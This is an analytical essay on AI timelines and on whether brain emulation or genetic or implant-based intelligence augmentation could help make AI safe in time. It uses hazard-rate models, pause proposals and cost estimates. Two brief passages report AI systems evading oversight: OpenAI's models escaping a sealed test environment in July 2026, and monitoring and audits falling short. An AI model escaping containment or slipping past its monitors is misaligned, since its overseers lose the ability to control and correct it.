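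A commenter under Ord's essay thinks most people should concentrate on early deadlines. The commenter argues that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, so each person's work matters more. An early deadline would also come in a world more like the present one, which is easier to plan for, and it would be more dangerous, so there is more risk to reduce. The commenter expects most work aimed at an early deadline to remain useful if the deadline turns out to be late, but doubts that most work aimed at a late deadline would be useful if the deadline came early. *Timelines to what?* compares the choice to fighting a fire, where arriving at once with a weak hose is better than arriving late with a powerful one.

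People who agree entirely about leverage could still choose different work if their forecasts differ. The commenter gives even odds that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. On those odds, a five-year project has to be twice as good as a quick one, but on Ord's it has to be only 1.25 times as good.

In the interview, Ord agrees that work for an early deadline is more concrete and more neglected, and he thinks governments give too little attention to the possibility of one. But he rejects blanket advice to take on only projects that produce results within a year or two. He wants people to specialise, so that somebody is ready whichever date turns out to be right. He thinks one person can reasonably plan for a particular date, but that it is a mistake to treat that date as certain and encourage everyone else to plan for it.

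This is a good answer to anyone who wants the whole field to hurry. The first few people to prepare for an early deadline take the best opportunities, so each further person adds less, and at some point long projects become the neglected work. But this doesn't settle how to divide the field between the two. The note from Forethought also casts doubt on whether early deadlines have more leverage overall, arguing that the usual case for them omits major considerations on the other side. The note is rough, by its own description, and nobody has measured leverage well enough to say which view is right.

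People also disagree about how much current work hedges against an early deadline. Ord thinks that those already working on AI risk hedge strongly against one, and perhaps bet on it. Another commenter replied that they do not hedge nearly enough, since many study problems other than alignment without asking how anyone would solve them if general AI came soon. This commenter thinks gaining time is more worthwhile than most people assume, because alignment research is less likely to finish if the deadline is early. A delay would also give every serial project more time, including those that nobody has yet thought to start.

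## What an earlier date or a longer pause is worth

The argument's fifth premise is that nobody will delay general AI long enough for emulated or enhanced researchers to help. Getting them to work sooner would also give them more time. Benson-Tilsen argues that if everything depends on one long-term plan, finishing it a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause in AI last a year longer. He has calculated the value of an earlier date for augmentation, and the LessWrong memo on emulation contains nearly the same calculation. However, he recommends investing heavily, while the memo mostly advises against it.

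### Getting help ten years sooner

Benson-Tilsen assumes a constant hazard rate h, here the yearly chance that an uncontrollable AI destroys humanity. The chance of getting through n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ. Suppose enhanced researchers would end the danger for good in year b, and somebody brings that forward to year a. The extra chance of survival is

gain = (1 − h)^a − (1 − h)^b,

which is the chance that the disaster would have happened between the two dates. The table compares help in year 40 with help in year 50. Benson-Tilsen works out the rows for 5% and 10%, and the others use the same formula.

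| Hazard rate | No disaster by year 40 | No disaster by year 50 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 6.4 |
| 2% | 44.6% | 36.4% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 12.9% | 7.7% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.013% | 0.001% | 0.01 |

The gain is largest at a rate of about 2%, because at lower rates there is less danger to avert in any decade, and at higher rates the disaster has nearly always happened before help arrives. A 5% rate means even odds of disaster within 14 years. Many people would call that a short timeline, but the gain from the ten years is still five percentage points. At 20%, the odds of disaster reach even after about three years, and the gain shrinks to roughly one in 8,000.

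*The benefit of intervening sooner*, which Benson-Tilsen published under his username, tsvibt (2022), gives a fuller version that allows for the time enhanced people would need. Once a method exists, the children take 20 years to grow up, then work through ten successive stages of research that take two years each on average. The whole plan takes 40 years on average. If the method exists today, the plan has a 13.5% chance of finishing before the disaster at a 5% hazard rate. Having the method in five years raises the chance of finishing in time by 2.3 percentage points compared with having it in ten years, and by 4.2 compared with fifteen.

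The 2022 post explicitly assumes that disaster is certain without the plan, and both versions assume that enhanced researchers eventually succeed. Correcting these assumptions reduces the gain in proportion. If half of all general AIs would be safe anyway, and enhanced researchers had only a 50% chance of success, the gain would fall from 5.2 points to 1.3, which is still large for a risk to everyone alive.

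The calculation also treats the date of the disaster and the progress of the plan as independent. They probably aren't, because better AI would speed up stem-cell research. The disaster and the plan's completion might then fall closer together, which could raise or lower the gain.

The result depends on the assumption of a constant hazard rate. At 5% a year, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the disaster has not happened by year 40, and the whole gain from getting help in year 40 instead of year 50 comes from those cases. If the disaster were instead equally likely in each of the next 27 years and certain by the end of them, the median date would be the same, but getting help those ten years earlier would be worth nothing.

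A long tail of late dates doesn't require a constant rate, however. Ord's forecast gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2038 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred years. That leaves 40% for the years between, or about 4.5 points a decade if evenly spread. Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. If the hazard rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, the expected gain is the average of the gains at those two rates, about 4 points. Calculating the gain from the average rate, 11%, would wrongly give less than 0.7 points. Most of the expected gain comes from the chance that AI is much slower than expected, so it depends more on how confident someone is in an early date than on the date itself.

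### A pause that may collapse

The LessWrong memo starts from a later point. General AI already exists, governments have agreed to stop developing it further, and an emulation project needs T months to finish. The danger is now that the moratorium collapses first, and h is the rate at which this happens each month. Having the emulation D months sooner helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed in just those months. When D is small,

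gain ≈ chance of lasting T months × chance of collapse in the next D = e^(−hT) × hD.

If h is very low, the moratorium would have lasted anyway. If h is very high, it collapses long before the emulation is ready. The gain is greatest where its rate of change with h, De^(−hT)(1 − hT), is zero. That happens when h = 1/T, so the moratorium lasts on average exactly as long as the project. The greatest possible gain is therefore

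D / (eT) = 0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

for a twelve-month project that finishes 0.3 months early. If the moratorium lasted three months on average, or ten years, the gain would be only about 0.2%. The memo settles on 0.3% as a reasonable overall figure.

The memo estimates that $100 million spent before general AI would save 0.3 months, or about nine days. According to the memo, working out the update rules will probably need AI that is close to general, and such an AI would also redo most of the earlier work. If general AI were ten years away, the whole field's spending until then would save about two months, and $100 million would be 15% of that spending.

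The memo gives a 1% chance that emulations are useful and the world also agrees on a moratorium. It assumes that, in that case, having emulations before the moratorium collapses would cut existential risk by ten percentage points. Multiplying the earlier 0.3% by 1% and 10% gives a reduction in existential risk of three in a million for $100 million. On these figures, investing $10 million might be worthwhile, but investing $1 billion would not be.

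### Ten years or nine days

For small changes, Benson-Tilsen's formula reduces to the memo's. The two give opposite advice because they use different numbers, and swapping those numbers shows how much they matter. If augmentation arrived nine days sooner instead of ten years sooner, the gain at a 5% hazard rate would be less than 0.02 points. If somebody could cut a twelve-month emulation project to nine months, the gain could reach about ten points, provided the moratorium existed.

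The memo's figure of nine days is a guess, but it does estimate what a given sum would buy. Benson-Tilsen gives no such estimate for his ten years. He concedes in his 2022 post that speeding up the plan by five or ten years may not be plausible, but argues that so few people work on augmentation that one more would make an unusually large difference. This is a good reason to expect the first investments to have a large effect for their size, but nobody has shown how many years any sum would save.

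The two calculations also depend on different events. Benson-Tilsen's requires AI to be late, and the chance that it hasn't arrived by year 40 is about 13% if the hazard rate is 5% a year. The memo's requires governments to halt a technology that already works and emulations to be useful, and it puts the chance of both at 1%. Someone who thought a moratorium much more likely would value emulation more highly, though even at 50% the benefit of spending $100 million would be only 15 chances in 100,000.

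### How long a pause would have to be

If a pause removes the danger completely while it lasts and work on augmentation continues, each year of the pause shortens the dangerous part of the wait by a year. The next table gives the chance of avoiding disaster until help arrives in year 40, for pauses that begin now.

| Length of pause | Hazard rate 5% | Hazard rate 10% | Hazard rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
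| None | 13% | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| 2 years | 14% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 10 years | 21% | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| 20 years | 36% | 12% | 1.2% |
| 30 years | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 40 years | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last years of a long pause are worth far more than the first. At a 5% rate, the first ten years add 9 points and the last ten add 40. A two-year pause by itself does almost nothing for augmentation, so its main value to people who want enhanced researchers is that governments might extend it.

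The table probably overstates the value of intermediate-length pauses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Suppose a 20-year pause raises the subsequent hazard rate from 5% to 10%. The chance of getting through the remaining 20 years is then 12%, slightly worse than with no pause.

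For reprogenetics to help in time, AI development would therefore have to halt soon and for several decades. Emulation would need a much shorter pause, perhaps one or two years plus the time the emulated researchers take to do their work, but that pause would have to come after general AI exists. At the present pace of research, an earlier pause would help emulation little.

Ordinary safety research can benefit from a shorter delay. In the earlier example of a ten-year programme, six times the staff could finish in five years. If the deadline were three years away, they would need a two-year delay to finish in time.

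### The pauses on offer

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause: one developer gives up some of its lead, a government imposes a moratorium, or countries agree to one. A leading developer can pause without anyone's permission, but only until a competitor catches up. Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months.

The company pauses of 2026 have stayed well within that limit. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, announced a longer delay that no incident had forced. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to alignment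 and security.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Google had released four new models since mid-October. Anthropic has also put general releases of new frontier models on hold, but this moves the deadline less, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

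Anthropic's other new measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. If self-improving AI took six more generations to reach the levels that worry him, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would total twelve weeks.

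Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Over six generations, the waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, about as long as the memo allows for an emulation. The real delay would be shorter if older models kept doing the research during the waits. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator and that Amodei doesn't propose a way to keep the officials in check.

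In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an earlier essay published in September, Amodei (2026) hopes for a longer delay. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his belief that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. He reasons that there is already a great deal to learn from today's models. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with China. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause, so once a model reached a set level of capability, developers could advance it further only with evidence that it was safe.

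Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a slowdown of a year or two is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping on safety research. Because America's lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. His group favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating. If the talks failed, it favors resuming as slowly as possible without falling behind.

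Yudkowsky and Soares would go further. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that the treaty for their proposed halt has no end date. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the race would have to stop even if weaker AI supplied the medical technology for augmentation.

| Pause | Length | What it could make time for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | New controls on existing systems |
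| Anthropic, from November 2026 | At least 6 weeks | Better security and some alignment work |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60–90 days per model | Study of each model before it helps build the next |
| Amodei's hope in September | 1–2 years | Some safety research, or an emulation if the delay follows general AI |
| Lifland's proposal | Many years | Slow safety research, perhaps adult augmentation |
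| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | No end date | A generation of enhanced researchers |

The longer pauses need governments to agree, and the first reactions were poor. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September essay but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In a passage Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei still says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. The people proposing pauses long enough for reprogenetics cannot carry them out, so premise 5 looks strong for that technology, though it looks weaker for emulation and ordinary safety research, which need less time.

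### What waiting costs people alive now

All these calculations count only the chance of avoiding disaster, so a longer pause always looks better. Bostrom's paper counts what delay would cost people who are alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence made ageing treatable and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance x that it kills everybody, would then lengthen the average life if

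(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if safety research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases, launching becomes the better choice once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but one person in forty would die during the year and miss the benefits.

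Bostrom sets aside the aim of minimising existential risk, which also counts all the people who might live in the future. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, makes that calculation. Here individual deaths don't count as a cost of waiting, and the only cost is the chance that something else drives humanity extinct in the meantime. The same rule of thumb fits both models:

risk at which to launch ≈ c / (c + r).

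Here c is the yearly loss from waiting and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.105 if the risk falls by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's death rate of 0.025, the answer is a risk of about 19%. With Binder's example of a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, it is about 1%. Research would take about thirty years to reduce a 20% risk to that level, compared with a wait of eight months in Bostrom's model. Thirty years is close to the time reprogenetics requires. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree by decades about how long to wait.

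Both models assume that safety improves gradually, whereas people who favour augmentation hope for a sudden improvement when better researchers arrive. Bostrom's figures can also be used to test that hope. Suppose that waiting thirty years would make superintelligence completely safe. At his death rate, 47% of the people now alive would live to see it. For people now alive as a group, the wait would be worthwhile only if launching now carried a risk above about 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is nearly certain, so on their view even people alive today should prefer to wait. If an emulation could make superintelligence completely safe in one year, a risk above about 2.4% would be enough to justify waiting.

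Bostrom's results also depend on how much people value the distant future. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the centuries they might gain count for less. The best launch date also varies between people, since the old and the ill have less time to wait than the young.

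In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once general AI exists, because people can then study the system itself. Most of the gain comes in roughly the first 16 months. For many starting risks, the best plan is to reach general AI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, where general AI is five years away and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. By the memo's estimate, the first emulation might be starting work just as that pause ended.

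Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, since nobody controls the date and attempts to change it can backfire. A moratorium might push development into secret military programmes, require oppressive enforcement, or become permanent. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. This last danger makes it hard to time a pause to suit both technologies, because reprogenetics needs one that begins soon, while emulation would benefit most from one that begins after general AI arrives.

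## Whether emulation or augmentation would itself leave less time

The calculations of what an earlier date is worth count only the help that emulation and augmentation would provide, assuming that work on them doesn't change the deadline. But emulation research might teach AI developers how brains learn long before it produces an emulated person, and enhanced people might be as good at building AI as at making it safe. Both technologies would also raise safety problems of their own, which people would have to solve in the same years.

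### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

Bostrom calls two technologies coupled when work on one tends to produce the other. *Superintelligence 27*, a guide to part of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, explains why he thought brain emulation was coupled to neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying any person and need not share human values. Researchers have to learn how a brain's parts work to copy it, and engineers could use the same knowledge to build neuromorphic AI. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that emulation work would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude, distorted copy of a human mind.

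*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the same worry when it claims that solving only 5% to 95% of emulation's problems would do harm. Nobody has measured these percentages, but the reasoning behind them is that the danger grows as research progresses, while the benefit comes only at the end. Some parts of the brain are much easier to measure and model than others, so researchers will understand some of them years before the rest. An incomplete emulation is no use to anyone who wants a trustworthy person, because the missing parts may be the ones that make people decent, but an AI company could still take the learning method it contains, enlarge it and train it for other purposes.

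Using machine learning to fill the gaps adds to the danger. If researchers cannot measure how a neuron changes over several hours, they can train a network to find a substitute that works equally well. But finding a rule that works is easier than finding the one human brains use. The resulting emulation might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then less and less like one as its inhuman way of learning changed it. The project would also have shown AI companies how to turn part of a brain into a capable machine.

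In the comments, the post's author adds that the danger follows from the rescue plan. Emulated people are supposed to save humanity by doing something that existing AI cannot, such as quickly raising their own intelligence. A successful project would have put that ability into a computer before it had a complete person, and others could then copy the ability. Leaving out learning would avoid this, but the result would be a human who lasts one minute, which would be about as useful as a present-day language model.

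One commenter accepts this argument for projects that aim at full emulation, but not for mapping the brain's wiring, or connectome. Thousands of small studies already examine how the cortex learns, so a complete map would add little that AI companies want. It could add much more for regions such as the hypothalamus, where a few thousand small groups of neurons help produce innate drives, perhaps including compassion. Biologists closely study about ten of these groups each year, so studying them all at that rate would take centuries. The commenter hopes the results would help with alignment. The author doubts this, and told another reader that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

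### A second risky transition

Even a complete emulation might not end the danger, because emulated people or their competitors could go on to build superintelligent AI. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, made a similar point, that emulation is not a stable resting point but may help people build safe AI. If a is the risk of disaster when emulations arrive and b is the risk when AI follows, then

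total risk = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Bostrom had several reasons to think that b would be lower than the risk of going straight to AI. Emulated people would already think fast and exist in large numbers, so AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. The group that developed emulation might also be far enough ahead to build AI without rushing to beat competitors.

Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 40% risk. If emulation carries a 15% risk and lowers the later AI risk to 25%, the total is 36%, a small improvement. But if there is also a one-in-four chance that the project produces neuromorphic AI first, with a 60% risk, the total rises to 42%, which is worse than going straight to AI. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest chance of producing neuromorphic AI first can cancel the benefit of emulation.

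According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition but was unsure whether it would reduce the combined risk of both transitions. He saw a better case for promoting emulation if people seemed unlikely to solve the control problem themselves and if emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time. In most current forecasts, the two arrive decades apart unless AI speeds up emulation.

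### The estimate of one day

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that spillover is negligible. It estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AI about a day closer, using a formula that amounts to

days closer = 365 × n × S/R.

Here n is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, S is the amount spent on emulation, and R is the world's yearly spending on neuroscience relevant to AI. The formula doesn't depend on how far away AI is. A longer wait leaves more progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but it also makes the $100 million a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then, and the two effects cancel.

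To estimate n, the memo sorts 20 major advances in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience. The idea of neural networks and the type of network long used to recognise images drew on it heavily. Five other advances drew on it a little, and the remaining 13 not at all. Because the clearest influences are decades old, the memo estimates n at 3% on average, with zero as the most likely value. It estimates R at $1–2 billion. The last column of the table extends the formula to a $30 billion project, which is within the range Schons hopes a human emulation will eventually cost.

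| Case | n | $100 million as a share of R | AI closer by, for $100 million | AI closer by, for $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days | 2 months |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days | 8 months |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days | 3 years |

The estimate of a day therefore applies to a small programme, whereas the argument about spillover mainly concerns a large one that gets close to success. The formula also treats emulation research as average neuroscience, although its purpose is to find out how the brain produces intelligence. The post acknowledges that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but attributes this to how little neuroscience has understood, so the historical record cannot settle the matter. Investors evidently think such knowledge could be valuable, since Flourish, a company the post mentions, has $500 million in funding, and one neuroscientist there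 describes the aim as discovering the brain's core algorithm.

Losing even a day could also outweigh the benefit of the investment. By the memo's figures, the same $100 million would reduce existential risk by about three in a million. If each extra year before general AI lowered the risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise it by about 20 in a million. The harm would exceed the benefit if an extra year lowered the risk by more than about 0.14 points. Both effects are tiny and the estimates are rough, but the lost time, which the memo dismisses, strengthens its advice against large investments in emulation.

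### How fast the first emulations would run

Many people have expected events to move very quickly once emulations exist. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society in which a typical emulation thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person, completing a year of thought in under nine hours. Hanson had also estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Each transition made growth about 140 to 250 times as fast. Another speedup of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks.

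The memo predicts much slower emulations because it starts from the hardware they would need. Its model has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, and recalculates all of them 10,000 times for each second of brain time. This takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which would require roughly 209,000 H100 chips. Moving the data could require up to a million chips. But most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that updated each synapse only when a signal arrived could skip more than 99.9% of the updates.

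The main limit would then be memory. Even if it stores numbers at lower precision, an emulation that learns needs about 3.5 million gigabytes for the state of its synapses. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so this would take about 44,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 assumes that engineers can also delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the emulation, which nobody has tested. At $2 per chip per hour, running one emulation on 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

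The chips also have to work in step, which limits the speed. Each step covers 100 microseconds of brain time, and every chip must finish it before any can begin the next. The chips therefore have 100 microseconds per step at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. A chip needs about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons, so the system can't run at ten times human speed. At Hanson's thousandfold speed, each step would have to finish in 0.1 microseconds, but sending a signal to another chip and back takes about 1 microsecond.

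The memo projects that the world will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of that would run 50 emulations. At five times human speed, they would do the work of 250 people and cost $17.5 billion a year. This would hardly change the pace of AI research, especially since the memo expects general AI to exist by then.

These figures come from rough calculations done partly with the AI model Claude, and different assumptions or hardware could overturn them. Simulating each neuron as a single point takes about a hundredth of the computing. If that is accurate enough, the main limit on speed would become the time chips take to communicate, and emulations might run tens of times faster than people, though still not a thousand times. New chips that kept memory and processing closer together could make them faster still. If neurons need more detail than the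 calculations assume, emulations would be slower and more expensive.

The largest saving might come from distillation, training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The memo cites Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough for the brain's cognitive work. If an emulation could be reduced to that, and its memory requirements shrank by the same factor, it would need about 15 H100s and cost $30 an hour, less than a human expert. According to the memo, such a copy probably would not stay faithful for months or years. This might not matter to AI companies, because a copy can do good work without being the same person.

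Falling prices would have a similar effect more slowly. At five times human speed, an hour of an emulation's thought costs $8,000, or 40 times the price of a senior expert. If computing costs halved every two years, the emulation would cost the same as the expert after about eleven years. Hanson's fast-growing society therefore remains possible later, but cheaper computing would also help AI, which would probably still do most of the work.

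### Questions to answer before the first human emulation

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggested scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, so that the technology would begin with more emulations. Scanning that early conflicts with the need to know what to record before destroying a brain.

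Eckersley and Sandberg also thought much depends on computer security. If owners can protect the machines that run emulations, open research should make the technology safer. If they can't, openness may make it more dangerous, and emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries. Eckersley and Sandberg leaned towards the view that owners can protect them, and tentatively recommended open research. The escape of OpenAI's models from a sealed test environment in July 2026 is evidence that owners can't. Openness would also give AI developers the partial results that worried Bostrom.

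Before anyone runs a human emulation, researchers would need answers to at least these questions:

- Does it keep the original person's values and judgement over months? Testers would have to study the person before the scan.
- Which parts did machine learning fill in, and could they fail in situations the tests did not cover?
- May the emulation change its own mind, and who checks the result?
- Who may copy, pause or delete it, and how will they stop others from stealing a copy?
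- What do its makers owe it if it suffers?

The last question arises before anyone scans a human brain. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) considers the moral status of emulated animals uncertain and proposes an analogy principle for judging how to treat them. Animal tests would still be useful. A commenter under the post points out that ordinary researchers can check whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse, while nobody can yet check in the same way whether an AI is aligned. But tests on mice cannot show whether a person's long-term values survive copying.

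The memo warns that small errors could leave an emulation effectively drunk or insane, and that even a perfect copy might not remain trustworthy in such strange circumstances. At five times human speed, testers could observe a year of an emulation's life in about ten weeks, although conversations with ordinary people would slow the testing. If general AI made emulation possible within a year or so, researchers would have little time to invent such tests and would need to have them ready beforehand.

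### Whether enhanced people would be safe

Enhanced people would start with human values, but people want power and status, can hide their intentions for years, and often behave worse once they have power. Some critics therefore argue that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI. Developers can read much of an AI's internal activity without its noticing, control what it learns from, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. They can do none of this with a person. Choosing genes for good character would require knowing how genes affect character, and each experiment would take about twenty years.

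The more people are enhanced, the harder it is to ensure that all of them are trustworthy. If each enhanced child cost $100,000, an annual budget of $1 trillion would pay for ten million. Unlike an aligned AI, which developers can copy perfectly, every enhanced person would be different. If each had a 99% chance of being trustworthy, the chance that all 100 people in a group were trustworthy would be about 37%.

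The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers this kind of worry with a more modest plan. Yudkowsky and Soares want a team of researchers only somewhat more intelligent than Einstein, with the same kind of brain and emotions as other people. These researchers would not have to stay sane while becoming superintelligent, as a self-improving emulation might. Yudkowsky and Soares think the remaining problems are manageable if the researchers are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in an institution with good incentives.

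This reply is strong for a small team, because its members don't all have to be trustworthy if they can check one another's work and none can act alone. It is weaker for millions of enhanced people whom the rest of society comes to depend on. The critics also overestimate how much inspection helps with AI, since OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's audits both fell short in 2026. People at least have long experience of judging one another, though not of judging anyone seven standard deviations above average.

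Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions would take time to meet, however. Altruism can't be observed in an embryo, so a reprogenetics programme would have to wait until the children grew up to select the altruistic ones. If raising intelligence slowly meant taking two generations, the plan would need roughly another 25 years. Adult augmentation fits the conditions better, because a programme could choose volunteers with a known record and stop after each small gain.

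### Faster progress on both sides

Enhanced people could leave less time for safety work even if they were perfectly trustworthy in private life, because some of them might choose to build AI. A commenter under the post expects them to do better research on both alignment and capabilities, which would leave the overall situation much the same.

Suppose enhanced researchers need 20 years to make AI safe, and the hazard rate is 5% a year. Their chance of finishing before disaster is 36%. If they work twice as fast but other enhanced researchers double the hazard rate, they need ten years at 10% a year, and their chance is 35%. If the hazard rate doubles and safety work goes no faster, their chance falls to 12%. Enhancement improves the odds only if it speeds up safety more than capabilities. Benson-Tilsen's calculation of the value of earlier help does not include such a rise in the hazard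 rate.

In the same discussion, the post's author argues that human successors would have our values because they are human. That may explain why they would want AI to be safe, but today's AI developers are human too, and many are racing despite the risks. A better argument is that enhanced researchers might recognise a false solution where others would not, so more of them would refuse to build a dangerous system. Nobody can test this before such researchers exist. Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on this argument, because they propose shutting down AI development, and enhanced researchers would have no race to join while the shutdown lasted.

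Augmentation methods also differ in how much they might advance AI. Reprogenetics depends mainly on genetics and stem cells, which reveal little about how the brain computes. Implants need much better access to the living brain. The post's author accepts that this could reveal some of the brain's methods, but thinks the risk could be worth taking if implants really raised intelligence. Children born through reprogenetics could not speed up AI research until the 2050s at the earliest, so if general AI arrives before then, they will have come too late either to hasten it or to help make it safe.
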